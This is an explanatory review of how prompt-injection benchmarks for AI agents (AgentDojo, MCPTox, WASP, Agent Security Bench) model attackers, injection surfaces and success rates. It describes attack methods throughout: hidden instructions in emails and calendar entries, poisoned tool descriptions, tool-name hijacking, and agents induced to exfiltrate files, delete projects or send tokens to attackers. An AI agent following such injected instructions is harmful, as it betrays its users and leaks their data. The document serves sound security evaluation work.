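# Threat models and injection placement in prompt-injection tests of AI agents

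## What an injection test measures and what its threat model must state

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model carries out a task by taking actions, such as searching a mailbox, editing a file or booking a hotel, rather than only writing a reply. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) says an agent takes in information from its surroundings, keeps its state over several turns, plans towards a goal, and changes its surroundings through tools or messages to other agents. A tool is a function that a developer offers to the model, such as one that looks up calendar entries. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, a short structured text with the function's name and the values to use. The surrounding software, not the model, then runs the function and adds the result to the text the model works from.

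That text is the context. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's work as a loop. The model receives the developer's and the user's prompts and writes a tool call. The software executes the call and adds the result to the context, and the model processes the whole context again before its next call. Ordinary programs have separate inputs for separate sources, but an agent puts everything in one context and uses separators to mark where the user's request ends and a tool's result begins. Designers generally treat the prompts as trusted and the tool results as untrusted, but the model processes all of it as one sequence, so a sentence in an email can steer it much as a sentence from the user would.

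Prompt injection exploits this. In the direct form, the attacker types instructions straight into the model's input. In the indirect form, the attacker places instructions in content that an agent reads while working for someone else. *Not what you've signed up for*, by Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (February 2023), named this form "indirect prompt injection". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) studies one type of it, which it calls "agent hijacking". CAISI's January 2025 technical post, *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, defines agent hijacking by its result, which is that the agent takes unintended, harmful actions.

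Greshake and colleagues demonstrated the attack on Bing Chat, then Microsoft's search chatbot. Its sidebar could read whatever web page the user had open, and text hidden from human visitors could influence the model. They also categorized the ways to deliver such text. An attacker can leave it on a public page for a search to retrieve, email it to someone whose assistant processes the inbox, or trick the user into copying and pasting it. A short initial text can also direct the model to fetch a longer one from elsewhere. These routes differ in the access they require and in how much they depend on chance. The demonstrations showed that the attack was possible, but measuring how often it succeeds requires benchmarks.

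### One test run from start to finish

Many of the published numbers come from the benchmark *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It simulates applications in which an agent does tasks such as office work and banking while an attacker's text lies in the data. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) illustrates the following case with successful attacks.

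The user asks who else is coming to a networking event on 26 May. This legitimate request is the user task. In the version of *AgentDojo* in Inspect Evals, a public collection of ready-made tests, the user also asks for the guests' email addresses. The model calls a calendar tool, and the software returns the entry for that day. The entry contains a slot, the exact spot where the benchmark inserts the injected text. The text is meant to achieve the attacker's goal, which in this case is an email with a short greeting and a set subject line, sent to a Gmail address unrelated to the event.

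Hofer and colleagues found two texts that worked against Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. One surrounds the goal with near-gibberish produced by an optimisation algorithm. The other, written by a second language model, imitates an urgent order from an administrator. In both cases the agent writes that it will send the email and then sends it.

Code then inspects the simulated mailbox and records a success for the attacker if the email went out. A second check tests whether the user got a correct answer. Debenedetti and colleagues used fixed code instead of a language model judge because text that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge.

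One design choice matters for everything that follows. For each user task AgentDojo stores the correct sequence of tool calls, and the attack code fills only slots in the output of those tools. An agent that does its job properly will therefore normally meet the injected text. (CAISI later repaired various bugs in the benchmark's default scenarios.)

The first version of AgentDojo has 629 cases across four settings, and it pairs every user task in a setting with every attacker goal in that setting. Workspace, which covers email, calendar and cloud files, has 40 user tasks and 6 attacker goals, which makes 240 cases. Slack, a team chat with web access, has 21 tasks and 5 goals (105 cases), Travel has 20 tasks and 7 goals (140 cases), and Banking has 16 tasks and 9 goals (144 cases). Later versions are larger. The US standards agency NIST added goals about mass data theft in its own copy, *AgentDojo-Inspect*,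 and the main project adopted them. Workspace now has 14 goals in Inspect Evals, which makes 560 cases in that setting alone.

So "tested on AgentDojo" does not specify which test was run. Inspect Evals reports a 47.7% success rate for a standard attack on GPT-4o in the original AgentDojo, and 31.4% for the same type of attack on the same model in its own version. That version uses a later set of tasks and different software around the model, and either could explain the gap.

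The choice of user tasks also limits what a test can measure. To answer a question about a guest list, the agent needs only facts from the calendar. Real users also tell agents to act on what they find, for instance to follow a configuration file. Wang and colleagues argue that existing benchmarks largely leave out such tasks, which makes defences that suppress tool output look more effective than they are.

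### What the success rate depends on

The attack success rate is the share of test runs in which the attacker achieves their goal, as defined by the test's own criterion. If yᵢ is 1 when the attacker succeeds in run i and 0 otherwise, the rate over N runs is (y₁ + … + y_N) / N.

A low attack success rate does not necessarily mean that a model resists injections. In the original experiments of Debenedetti and colleagues, Command R+ had the lowest rate of ten models, about 1%, but it also solved only a quarter of the user tasks with no attacker present. A model that cannot complete the user's tasks will often fail at the attacker's too, even when it tries to follow the injection.

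The rate also depends on six assumptions about the attack: who the attacker is, where they can write, what they know and how often they may try, whether the agent reads the injected text, when that text takes effect, and what counts as success. Suppose a firm tests an office assistant that can read email, calendar and cloud files and can send email. The user asks it to summarise the morning's unread email and the day's meetings. The attacker wants it to send a contract from the cloud drive to an outside address. The table lists the six assumptions for this invented test and, for each, one change and its expected effect.

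| Assumption | In the invented test | One change | Expected effect on the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | An outsider with no account at the firm | The company that supplies the email tool | Rises or stays level |
| Place | The body of one email | The text of a calendar invitation | Could go either way |
| Knowledge and attempts | Knows neither the model nor the user task; sends one email | One email on each of 25 mornings, and one success is enough | Rises |
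| Exposure | Certain, since the agent opens all unread email | The agent opens only what a search returns | Falls |
| Timing | The text acts in the same run | The text acts in a later session, through a note the agent saved | Falls for any single later session |
| Success | The contract reaches the outside address | The agent tries to send it, even if a filter stops the email | Rises |

The first row follows from what each attacker has access to. A tool provider, meaning whoever writes a tool's code, description or replies, can put into a reply anything that an outsider could put into an email, and can also write in places the outsider can't. The provider's best attack should therefore do at least as well as the outsider's.

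The second row has no such logic behind it, but a controlled experiment helps. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models in AgentDojo's four settings, putting byte-for-byte identical text in one of two surfaces: the output of a tool that the attacker controls, or that tool's description. (A surface is a kind of content the agent reads and someone else can write; surface and position together make up the placement.) Gemini-3-Flash went from 8.8% with the text in the output to 74.6% with it in the description, while GPT-4.1 went from 54.9% to 6.8%. In 35 of the 78 possible pairs of models, which model looked safer depended on the surface.

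The size of the understatement varies by model, though. Testing only tool outputs understated the worse of the two rates by 1.4 percentage points for the median model, and the mean of 9.1 points comes largely from Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.4. The comparison did not include email bodies and calendar invitations, which may well differ less from each other than outputs and descriptions do. Still, the result is reason enough to measure a second surface before assuming that the first one represents it.

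The evidence indicates that attacks succeed more often when they are tailored to the target model and when the attacker can make repeated attempts. CAISI tested an agent based on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases. Red-teamers (people who attack a system to test it) from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote attacks for that model. The best of these succeeded in 81% of cases on user tasks not used to develop it. In a separate comparison across five attacker goals, allowing 25 attempts instead of one raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%.

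That model is old, but repetition also mattered with GPT-5, which is much more resistant. Hofer and colleagues' best method had a success rate of just under 5% against it, yet for 30% of the pairs of user task and attacker's goal, at least one of four independent attempts succeeded. Whether any attack works is less informative when enough people are trying. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes more than 250,000 attempts by over 400 participants on 13 frontier models, with at least one success against every model.

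Exposure means that the injected text enters the agent's context during a run. If the agent in the invented test opens only some of its email, the runs in which it never opens the attacker's message count as failed attacks. This lowers the attack success rate even though the model is no more resistant to injection.

The effect of timing is harder to judge because there is little evidence. Chu sorts attacks by whether they act within one call to the model, within one session, across sessions through stored memory, or in a slower class that includes attacks lying dormant in the model's weights until a trigger appears. Among the 116 papers in the survey, which runs to April 2026, Chu found no benchmark that tests either of the last two classes. An attack through stored memory can fail at more steps, because the agent has to save the injected text and a later session has to retrieve it. Over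 many weeks, however, the saved text has many chances to take effect. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in AgentDojo, which does not cover a user who gives several tasks in one continuing context. In that setting, injected text could tell the agent to wait for a task that comes with the tools the attack needs.

The same runs can yield very different success rates, depending on what counts as success. One attack goal in AgentDojo's Travel setting is to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and also email the user's personal details to the attacker. Against GPT-4o it succeeded in 0% of cases, but the agent often did one of the two things. Counting either action as success would have produced a much higher rate. Averaging over several goals can also obscure what the attacks achieved. The 57% average that CAISI reported covers both an innocuous email to a stranger and the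 theft and deletion of the user's files followed by a ransom demand.

### Inflated, deflated, and compared with what

Relative to a stated deployment, a measured rate is inflated if it is higher than the rate the same agent would show there, and deflated if it is lower. Suppose the invented test gives 20%. For a firm whose assistant opens email only from colleagues, that figure is probably inflated, since an outsider's message would rarely reach the model. For a firm that runs the same assistant on a public support inbox, where strangers write all day and can try again, it is probably deflated. A single test can also err in both directions, because guaranteed exposure to the injection raises the rate while the limit of one attempt lowers it. The net error is then unknown without further measurement.

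Whether such an error matters depends on what the test is for. A worst-case test is meant to find out how far a capable and well-placed attacker could get, so its designer deliberately makes assumptions that favour the attacker. Hofer and colleagues, for instance, follow Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography and assume that the attacker knows the agent's whole design, including its prompt templates and tools. Such a test is useful to someone deciding whether an agent may touch payroll data, or which of two defences to install, even though few real attackers know this much.

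A forecast of field risk, by contrast, estimates how often attacks will succeed against this agent in this deployment over some period. It requires facts that laboratory tests of the agent cannot provide, such as how many hostile messages arrive, how many of them the agent opens and what the senders want. Both kinds of test are legitimate, but it is a mistake to quote the result of one as if it came from the other.

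A high attack success rate in a worst-case test is easier to interpret than a low one. It shows that an attack exists under the stated assumptions, whereas a low rate shows only that the attacks tried mostly failed. The 11% rate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet looked reassuring until people tried to break that model specifically.

AgentDojo with its default attack is not well suited to producing either a worst-case figure or a forecast. It makes the worst-case assumption that the agent is almost certain to encounter the injected text, but it uses a stock text and a single attempt, which is much milder than what a determined attacker would do. To get a worst-case figure, a designer has to write attacks for the specific model being tested and allow repeated attempts. For a forecast, the designer has to replace the near-certain encounter with an estimate of how often the agent would come across the text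 in use.

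## Choosing the attacker: an outside author, a site owner or a tool provider

A benchmark can place hostile text in a tool's reply without specifying who could have written it, but the attacker's identity determines which deployments the result applies to. For example, a firm that uses only tools it built itself has little reason to fear a dishonest tool provider, but it still receives email from strangers.

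The attacker in most published tests is an outside author, a site owner or a tool provider. An outside author is a stranger who can add content to a service the agent reads, for instance by sending an email or posting a review. A site owner controls a whole web page or account record, such as a shop's listing on a marketplace.

| Attacker | What it can write | What it must first obtain | Defences that apply |
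|---|---|---|---|
| Outside author | One contribution among other people's, within the limits the service sets | An ordinary account, or only the victim's address | Filters on tool replies; moderation by the service |
| Site owner | Everything in its own page or record | A domain or a listing, and a reason for the agent to visit | Filters on tool replies; key facts held in fields the owner cannot edit |
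| Tool provider | The tool's description, its code and every reply | A place in the agent's tool set, through installation or by compromising a tool already there | Review before installation and after every change; limits on the data the tool receives; filters on tool replies |

Filters on tool replies work the same way against outside authors and site owners, because text from both reaches the agent inside a tool's reply. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) tested a filter in which a second language model receives the user's task and the reply, then removes instructions unrelated to the task. On AgentDojo, this reduced the success rate of a stock attack on GPT-4o to 0%. A sequence of stronger attacks in the Slack setting, ending with attacks that a model wrote with knowledge of the filter, succeeded in 30% of cases.

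This filter never receives the tools' descriptions, so it does nothing about text that a tool provider puts there. Bhagwatkar and colleagues also built a filter that removes data the task doesn't require from the arguments, which are the values the model sends to a tool. In principle, that limits what a dishonest provider can collect. However, the researchers assume that the tools are secure apart from serving poisoned data, so they did not test the filter against such a provider. This second filter also uses the tool's description to select what to keep, so a dishonest provider could influence it through that description.

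### Why a tool provider is stronger

A tool provider has an advantage over an outside author even before the user has asked for anything. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. The agent's software connects to a program called an MCP server, fetches the name and description of each tool it offers, and adds them to the model's context. Once someone has connected the server, the provider's descriptions will be in the context before the first request, whereas an outside author's text reaches the model only if the agent opens the right email.

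The tool provider's next advantage is that it receives the arguments when the agent calls its tool. An outside author who wants a confidential contract must get the agent to read the contract and then send it somewhere. If the user asks for a translation of that contract, the company that runs the translation tool receives the text as an argument, without any injection. This requires the tool to run on the provider's computers or to have network access. The provider can also learn something about the user's task from the arguments, while an outside author usually has to guess it.

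The provider then writes the whole reply, whereas a reviewer's text reaches the agent alongside other reviews, in a format someone else designed. The provider can also make the reply depend on the arguments, so the tool can work normally during a security review and for most customers, and return hostile text only when a request looks valuable.

Finally, a provider can change the tool after someone has approved it. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) studies such changes in WebMCP, a new protocol that lets a website offer tools directly to a visiting agent. Because the site supplies the tools, its owner also acts as a tool provider. The attacker in the study controls a third-party script, such as advertising code, that an honest site loads. It is at first neither the site owner nor a tool provider, but it uses the script to alter the list of tools the agent sees.

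The researchers ran GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four tasks, including an online checkout and a graphics-driver update. They counted an attack as successful if the agent called the malicious tool and task data reached the attacker's server, though in their set-up calling the tool always sends the data. When the script registered a malicious tool under a legitimate tool's name before the legitimate one had loaded, the attack succeeded in every run on all three models. But the agents finished only 17% of the user tasks, which a user would probably notice.

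Misleading descriptions were less reliable and harder to notice. In one condition, the malicious tool had its own function and its description presented it as a required step in the workflow. This attack succeeded in 78% of runs with GPT-5.4, 62% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 38% with Claude Opus 4.6, and the agents completed 81% of the user tasks. In a separate test of the description's parts, attacks using only a flag that marked the tool as read-only succeeded in 87% of runs on average, compared with none for a neutral version.

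It is less clear how late such a change can come. In the main experiment, the script replaced a legitimate tool after a trigger condition was met but before the agent's first call, and succeeded in 94% of runs. In a separate timing test, replacement always worked before the agent started and never worked after the agent had fetched its tool list. Lee and colleagues attribute the failures to the attacker missing the first call, but two of the three failed timings came before that call. The agent may have kept using the list it had already fetched. Misleading descriptions still worked later in a session, but their success rate fell from 82% before any sensitive data had entered the context to 28% just before the final action.

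Lee and colleagues propose tying each tool's identity to the web origin that registered it, restricting the data that third-party tools may receive, and logging every registration and call. These defences address this attacker but would not stop a hostile product review. *MCPSecBench* (2025) likewise separates protections that work before a server runs from those that work during the interaction. It also includes an attack that doesn't depend on persuading the model, in which a malicious server exploits a flaw in the software that connects to it and runs commands on the user's machine. A test limited to injected text therefore covers only part of what a tool provider can do.

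### How well poisoned descriptions work

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tests attacks placed only in a tool's description. The benchmark uses 353 real tools from 45 working MCP servers and has 1,348 generated cases, each of which adds one poisoned tool to a server's legitimate ones. The poisoned tool never has to run, because its description contains instructions for the agent to misuse a legitimate tool, for example by reading a private key before creating a file or by changing the recipient of an email.

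The test assumes that the user has already connected the malicious server. The researchers put the poisoned description into the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before the user's request), gave the model an ordinary request and recorded the tool calls it wrote. Across 20 model settings, the mean attack success rate was 36.5%, and the highest was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini. Descriptions that altered a value in a call the user wanted anyway succeeded most often, at 46.7% on average. Descriptions disguised as a background rule requiring an extra action succeeded least often, at 26.7%.

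Models rarely refused, and even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, did so in under 3% of cases. When an attack failed, it was usually because the model carried on with the user's request as if the hostile text weren't there. Turning on Qwen3-32B's reasoning mode raised the attack success rate from 23.7% to 58.5%.

One scoring rule makes these figures understate the attack's success for a real tool provider. Wang, Gao and colleagues counted it as a failure when the model called the poisoned tool itself, because the attack was then no longer stealthy. Such calls made up 18.9% of the failures they analysed, but they would be useful to a provider who wants to collect the arguments passed to its tool.

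A later benchmark, *When the Manual Lies* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), reports much higher attack success rates, from 72.3% for Qwen3 32B to 99.7% for GPT-4o. It ran 32 cases five times each on eight models, including Claude 4 Sonnet, inside an isolated test computer. It counted an attack as successful only if it caused observable harm on the machine, such as a changed file or data sent out.

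The gap between the two benchmarks remains for models tested in both. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a rate of 34.3% in MCPTox and 89.3% in the later test, and DeepSeek-R1 had rates of 70.9% and 90.0%. Both tests assume a tool provider who can write a description. They differ in the wording of the attacks, the software around the model, and whether the user's request requires the poisoned tool, and no experiment separates these causes. Readers therefore need to know who the attacker is to interpret a rate, but that alone is far from enough to determine the rate.

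Liu and colleagues also compared two ways for the provider to get into the tool set. Attacks succeeded in 82.8% of runs when the attacker published a new tool, and in 95.2% when the attacker altered the description of a trusted one. They suggest that agents scrutinise familiar tools less. That may explain some of the gap, but the result can't show how much, because the wording also differed. The hostile action was presented as a requirement in the new tools and disguised as routine maintenance in the altered ones.

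A general-purpose safety filter based on Llama Guard, a model that classifies unsafe text, did little to stop the attack. With the filter, the attack success rate fell from 99.7% to 84.4% for GPT-4o and rose slightly, from 98.0% to 99.8%, for a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Filters designed to detect openly harmful requests tend to miss the hostile instruction, probably because it reads like an operating requirement of the tool.

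All of these models are old. Lee and colleagues tested newer ones, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, so their results are better evidence that descriptions still matter, although they rest on far fewer cases. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted a very long description padded with compliance language in all 40 runs, while Gemini 2.5 Flash followed it in 72%.

### When the benchmark does the attacker's work

A benchmark that unintentionally gives its attacker a tool provider's broad powers can exaggerate the risk from other attackers. The clearest case is Agent Security Bench (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). Bhagwatkar and colleagues re-examined it and found that it gave the attacker more power than even a tool provider would have.

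The benchmark gives an agent a request and a list of tools, some of which belong to the attacker. The agent breaks the request into at least two steps and selects tools for each. In one published example, a financial agent must assess an investment in a new sector. It plans to use a market-data tool and then a portfolio tool, but not LoanFraud, a third tool on the list. The benchmark's own code then adds LoanFraud to both steps. If the agent calls LoanFraud, the attack succeeds.

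Bhagwatkar and colleagues removed the forced addition and let the agent choose from the full list, which still contained the attacker's tools. In their detailed results, GPT-4o's attack success rate without any defence fell from 67.50% to 9.25%. Their summary table gives the starting rate as 73.58%, but the detailed results show that figure for GPT-4o with a delimiter-based defence. With either starting rate, most of the measured success against GPT-4o depended on the benchmark overriding the agent's choice of tools.

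The correction lowered Llama 3.3 70B's rate much less, from 62.58% to 52.92%. Bhagwatkar and colleagues also observed that this model tends to call every available tool at every step. If so, it would call the attacker's tool even without an injection, and the remaining 52.92% may result more from indiscriminate tool use than from hostile instructions.

One defence of the original design is that attackers do poison tool registries, the public catalogues from which people install tools. Users do install malicious tools, which then become available to their agents. Chu treats the ecosystem of suppliers and registries as a separate layer from the execution of tools, and argues that a control at one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. On that view, a benchmark for registry attacks is worth having, and a good result against hostile emails is no evidence that an agent can resist a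 registry attack.

This is right about the threat, but it doesn't justify the higher figure. An attacker who publishes a tool can give it an attractive name and a persuasive description, but cannot insert it into the agent's plan after the model has made it. The corrected version models a poisoned registry better than the original did, because the hostile tools are available and the agent decides whether to use them.

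The corrected 9.25% is not a good estimate for a registry attack either. Few real attackers would name a tool LoanFraud, and one who worked on the description might succeed far more often, as the WebMCP results suggest. The benchmark can also inflate the figure, because it counts any call to an attacker tool as a successful attack, even though some of these tools perform harmless operations. Bhagwatkar and colleagues recommend that evaluators stop using the benchmark's numbers, which seems fair given how many other faults they found. For example, the tools take no arguments, so the test cannot measure one of the main things a tool provider gains.

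### An attacker left open to interpretation

InjecAgent, a 2024 benchmark by Zhan, Liang and colleagues, fixes a tool call and its reply in advance, with the attacker's text in the reply, and checks what the model does next. This setup leaves open who wrote the reply. Bhagwatkar and colleagues describe the attacks as coming from malicious tools, while Wang, Gao and colleagues describe them as poisoned data, such as a user review, that an otherwise ordinary tool retrieves.

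The mechanism is compatible with either reading, so each case has to be judged separately. In one case, the user asks for the latest email about a project, and the email tool's reply contains an instruction about giving an emergency vehicle priority at certain road junctions. Anyone who can email the user could have written that instruction, even if the tool provider is honest. If the hostile text appeared in a field that only the service fills in, such as an account balance, the attacker would have to be the tool provider or someone who had broken into the service.

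The meaning of the benchmark's results depends on which attacker is assumed. In its basic setting, Bhagwatkar and colleagues measured attack success rates of 8.3% for GPT-4o and 69.3% for Llama 3.3 70B. These rates are too high for an outside author wherever the test case gives the attacker a field that outsiders can't write to. They are probably too low for a tool provider, because the benchmark's fixed replies can't adapt to the agent's arguments and its tool descriptions contain no hostile text.

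A designer cannot turn a test of an outside author into a test of a tool provider just by moving the injections from tool replies to tool descriptions. Wang, Gao and colleagues put InjecAgent's injections into tool descriptions and tested them against Qwen3-8B with reasoning on. The attack success rate was 0.1%, compared with 41.8% for descriptions they had written for the purpose. They point out that the borrowed texts name an action without saying when to take it. That is enough in a tool's reply, which is the newest text in the context, but a description sits among many others until a request makes it relevant. A fair test of a tool provider needs text written for the places that only a tool provider can reach.

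### What a site owner can do with its own record

*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found large effects from an attacker who controls only their own listing, which looks like a weak position by comparison. The attacker is a business promoting a product or service. The paper calls it a provider, but it supplies no tools, so it belongs with site owners. It can write text attached to its own offer, but it can't change the offer's public facts, rival offers, the agent's tools and permissions, or the user's private data. It also knows nothing about the user.

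The attack uses the information the agent has about the user. The hostile text contains only general directions. It tells the agent to keep the offer in focus, connect the user's needs and history with the offer's real features, and propose follow-up help such as a setup checklist. The agent fills in the personal details, so the same text can be used for every user and the business doesn't need to receive any private information.

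In each test case, GPT-5 helped a simulated user choose among three candidates. The researchers ran 144 cases for each combination of three agent environments and six models playing the user, once with neutral text in the target candidate's listing and once with the full attack. They counted a case as a success if the simulated user explicitly chose the target. Averaged over the six user models, the success rate rose from 9.5% with neutral text to 86.9% with the attack in the first environment, from 15.9% to 62.8% in the second, and from 27.0% to 60.6% in the third.

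With GPT-5 also playing the user in the first environment, instructions to promote the target raised its share from 11.8% to 43.8%. Adding an instruction to tie the offer of follow-up help to the user's circumstances raised it to 79.9%. Offering follow-up help without that tie did no better than promotion alone.

The customers in these tests were language models, so the figures don't estimate how often real people would give in. The target also always met the user's core requirements, so the harm is a biased choice among acceptable options, much milder than a stolen contract. In a marketplace with hundreds of listings, the agent would be less likely to read any particular one, and rival sellers could inject text too.

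The study still matters for the choice of attacker, because a reply filter like the one described earlier may well miss this text. That filter removes instructions unrelated to the user's task, and advice about which product to recommend is closely related to it. Wang, Wang and colleagues did not test defences, so this is a guess. A platform can also defend against a site owner by giving the agent the verified facts of each listing and withholding the seller's free text, though the agent then loses any useful information in that text.

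### Could the attacker do this with an ordinary user account?

The designer can sort most cases by asking whether the attacker needs only an account on the service whose data the agent reads, provided the question covers everything the test lets the attacker do and not only the wording of the injection. An attacker who can send a calendar invitation or post a hotel review needs only an account, and is an outside author. A seller who edits its own listing may also need only an account if anyone can open a shop, but it controls a whole record and should count as a site owner. An attacker who needs to run a web domain is also a site owner.

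Asking who the attacker is often shows that a test gives them more power than its designers intended. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the benchmark replaces the items and amounts in the bill with the injected text. The company that sent the bill could do that, but a stranger who can only add a comment to the file could not. Bhagwatkar and colleagues repaired cases like this so that the original content stays in place, and the overall attack success rate against GPT-4o barely changed, from 34.2% to 34.3%. Replacing the content had mainly prevented the agent from finishing the user's task.

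An attacker may need only an ordinary account to publish a tool in an open registry, but the tool reaches an agent only if someone installs it. A test that starts with the tool already installed assumes this step has succeeded, so its result applies only to users who have installed a malicious tool. To estimate the risk for all users, the designer also needs to know how often people install such tools.

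The WebMCP attacker is not an outside author, because a visitor's account on a shop's website doesn't let anyone run scripts in other customers' browsers. An attacker who has compromised a script on the page has a tool provider's powers there, so the test belongs in the tool provider class. The original Agent Security Bench fits none of the three classes. Its attacker adds entries to a plan the agent has already made, which requires control of the agent's own software. An attacker with that control would have little need to inject text.

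## Listing the places an attacker can write to

After choosing an attacker, the designer has to decide where in the test that attacker can write. Reusing a benchmark's existing slots is quick, but they may include places the attacker could never reach and omit places anyone can write to for free. The designer can find both errors before running the test by making a surface inventory, which is a list of the places the attacker can write to.

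The designer begins by listing everything the agent reads. A good way is to run the agent on ordinary tasks and log all the text that enters its context, because the log will include items people rarely think of as content, such as file names, error messages and senders' names. The designer then adds whatever the tools the agent didn't use in those tasks could return, and any text the software copied into a store beforehand.

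For each item, the designer then records who can write to it and what they need to do so, such as money, an account, a purchase that a shop requires before it accepts a review, or a maintainer's approval. The designer removes every item the chosen attacker can't write to and compares what remains with the benchmark's slots.

Listing these places takes little work for a single website. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev et al., 2026) presents a defence that hides text from the agent if the site's owner can't vouch for it. On GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit, 15 to 30 handwritten rules per site covered all such text. A language model can also draft the list. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the same sites from the structure of each page with the text removed, so that hostile text could not influence the labels. Of the groups of page elements that either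 the model or the humans marked as untrusted, the model missed none on Reddit, 5.8% on Booking.com and 8.5% on GitLab.

The table below applies the procedure to an office assistant with a mailbox, a shopping agent on a marketplace and a coding agent in a public repository, each attacked by an outside author. The last column is an assessment of coverage in AgentDojo and two other benchmarks, based on their own descriptions. *WASP*, which Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) built at Meta, tests browser agents on a code-hosting site and a forum. *INFUSE*, by Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), tests agents that work in a terminal. "Over-represented" means that the benchmarks test a surface this attacker could rarely write to, or test one surface far more than others that are just as easy to reach.

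| What the agent reads | Who can write it, and at what cost | Open to an outside author? | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox: body of an incoming email | Anyone with the address, free | Yes | Over-represented |
| Mailbox: sender's name and subject line | Anyone with the address, free | Yes | Missing |
| Mailbox: attachment | Anyone with the address, free | Yes | Thin |
| Mailbox: calendar invitation | Anyone with the address, if the calendar accepts outside invitations | Usually | Covered |
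| Mailbox: file in the firm's cloud drive | Staff, and outsiders with whom staff share it | Rarely | Over-represented |
| Shop: customer review | Any customer, sometimes only after a purchase | Yes | Covered |
| Shop: seller's listing | The seller | No, only to the seller | Missing |
| Shop: advertisement or embedded frame | An advertiser or supplier, for a fee or under a contract | Only by paying | Missing |
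| Repository: issue or comment | Anyone with an account, free | Yes | Over-represented |
| Repository: proposed code change | Anyone with an account, free | Yes | Missing |
| Repository: user names and project names | Anyone with an account, free | Yes | Thin |
| Repository: README, source code, configuration | Maintainers, or a stranger whose change they accept | Rarely | Over-represented |
| Repository: output of a program | The program's authors, or anyone whose input it prints | Sometimes | Covered |

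A surface that is over-represented for one attacker may be appropriate for another. AgentDojo's cloud files suit a test of a dishonest colleague, and INFUSE's source files suit a test in which the user downloads a stranger's project. The mismatch matters only when someone quotes the result as the risk from strangers.

A designer can also remove too many places from the list. A user's sent mail, for example, belongs on it even though only the user writes those messages, because a reply often quotes the message it answers, which may come from a stranger. The designer should therefore record where text gets copied as well as where people first write it.

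### WASP and the attacker with an ordinary account

Evtimov and colleagues built WASP because they thought earlier tests of web agents gave the attacker too much power. Some let the attacker control the whole page, but someone who controls a shop's checkout form can collect card numbers from every visitor without hijacking an agent. Others drew coloured text over the pages of honest sites without explaining how an outsider could put it there. The researchers also objected to attack goals such as making the agent print a set phrase, which shows that the agent obeyed the attacker but not that any harm could follow.

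WASP uses working copies of two websites: GitLab, where programmers store code and discuss faults in threads called issues, and a forum modelled on Reddit. The attacker can open an issue, write a post or comment, but cannot change the page layout, create a pop-up or edit other people's comments. The attacker also has no access to the agent's internals.

The attacker has 21 possible goals, 12 on GitLab and 9 on the forum, and the researchers checked that each one is achievable on its site. The GitLab goals include deleting the user's project, adding the attacker as an owner, and creating an access token and sending it to the attacker's web address. The forum goals include changing the email address on the user's account and downvoting a post.

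The user tasks are deliberately easy, such as adding a thumbs-up to an issue. Each attacker goal appears with two user tasks, and each of the resulting 42 combinations has two versions of the injection, for 84 cases in total. One version gives the instructions in plain text, and the other hides them in the address of a link. The link version can work on agents that keep no memory of the previous page, because the instructions are still in the address when the agent reaches the next page.

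WASP reports two rates. The first is how often the injection diverted the agent from the user's task, as judged by a language model that reads the agent's reasoning and actions. The second is how often the attacker achieved their goal, which code checks by inspecting the final state of the site. WASP calls the second rate "end-to-end", but every run begins by directing the agent to the page that contains the injection, so WASP does not measure how often an agent would find that page by itself.

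In the first version of the paper, from April 2025, the researchers tested 13 combinations of model, surrounding software and defence. Depending on the combination, the injection diverted the agent (a partial success) in 17% to 86% of cases, but the attacker achieved the goal in only 0% to 17%. OpenAI's o1 had the highest rate of both. The abstract of the final version, which Evtimov and colleagues published at NeurIPS 2025, still gives "up to 86%" for partial success but describes completed attacks without a figure.

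Evtimov and colleagues attribute the gap between the two rates to "security by incompetence". They labelled GPT-4o's actions by hand and found that its first action served the attacker in nearly half the cases. After that, it often clicked on something irrelevant and occasionally returned to the user's task.

The attacker in these tests knew the user's task and could mention it in the injection. Evtimov and colleagues also tested a weaker, "task-agnostic" attacker, who didn't know the task. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a warning about injections in its prompt, the weaker attacker diverted it in 32% of cases, compared with 50% for the attacker who knew the task. The share of completed attacks fell from 3.6% to zero.

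If incompetence was the main protection, more capable models should complete more attacks. The later results are mixed, and they don't show a simple rise:

- Nikolić and colleagues report that the original WASP attacks no longer succeed against recent models.
- Villa and Tan (2026), in *Prismata*, ran two sets of 21 WASP cases on GPT-5.4-mini without a defence. One attack succeeded in the first set and none in the second, whether they counted diversions or completed goals.
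- Li, Chew and colleagues, in *WARP*, give a success rate of 27.0% on WASP across six frontier models. Their abstract does not specify which of WASP's two rates this is.

The differences between the models and between the two rates may each explain some of the disagreement. *PIArena* (2026) reuses WASP's 84 cases but reduces each to one saved page, and GPT-4o judges the model's response by WASP's criterion for diversion. Its figures are therefore more comparable to the range of 17% to 86% than to the rates for completed attacks.

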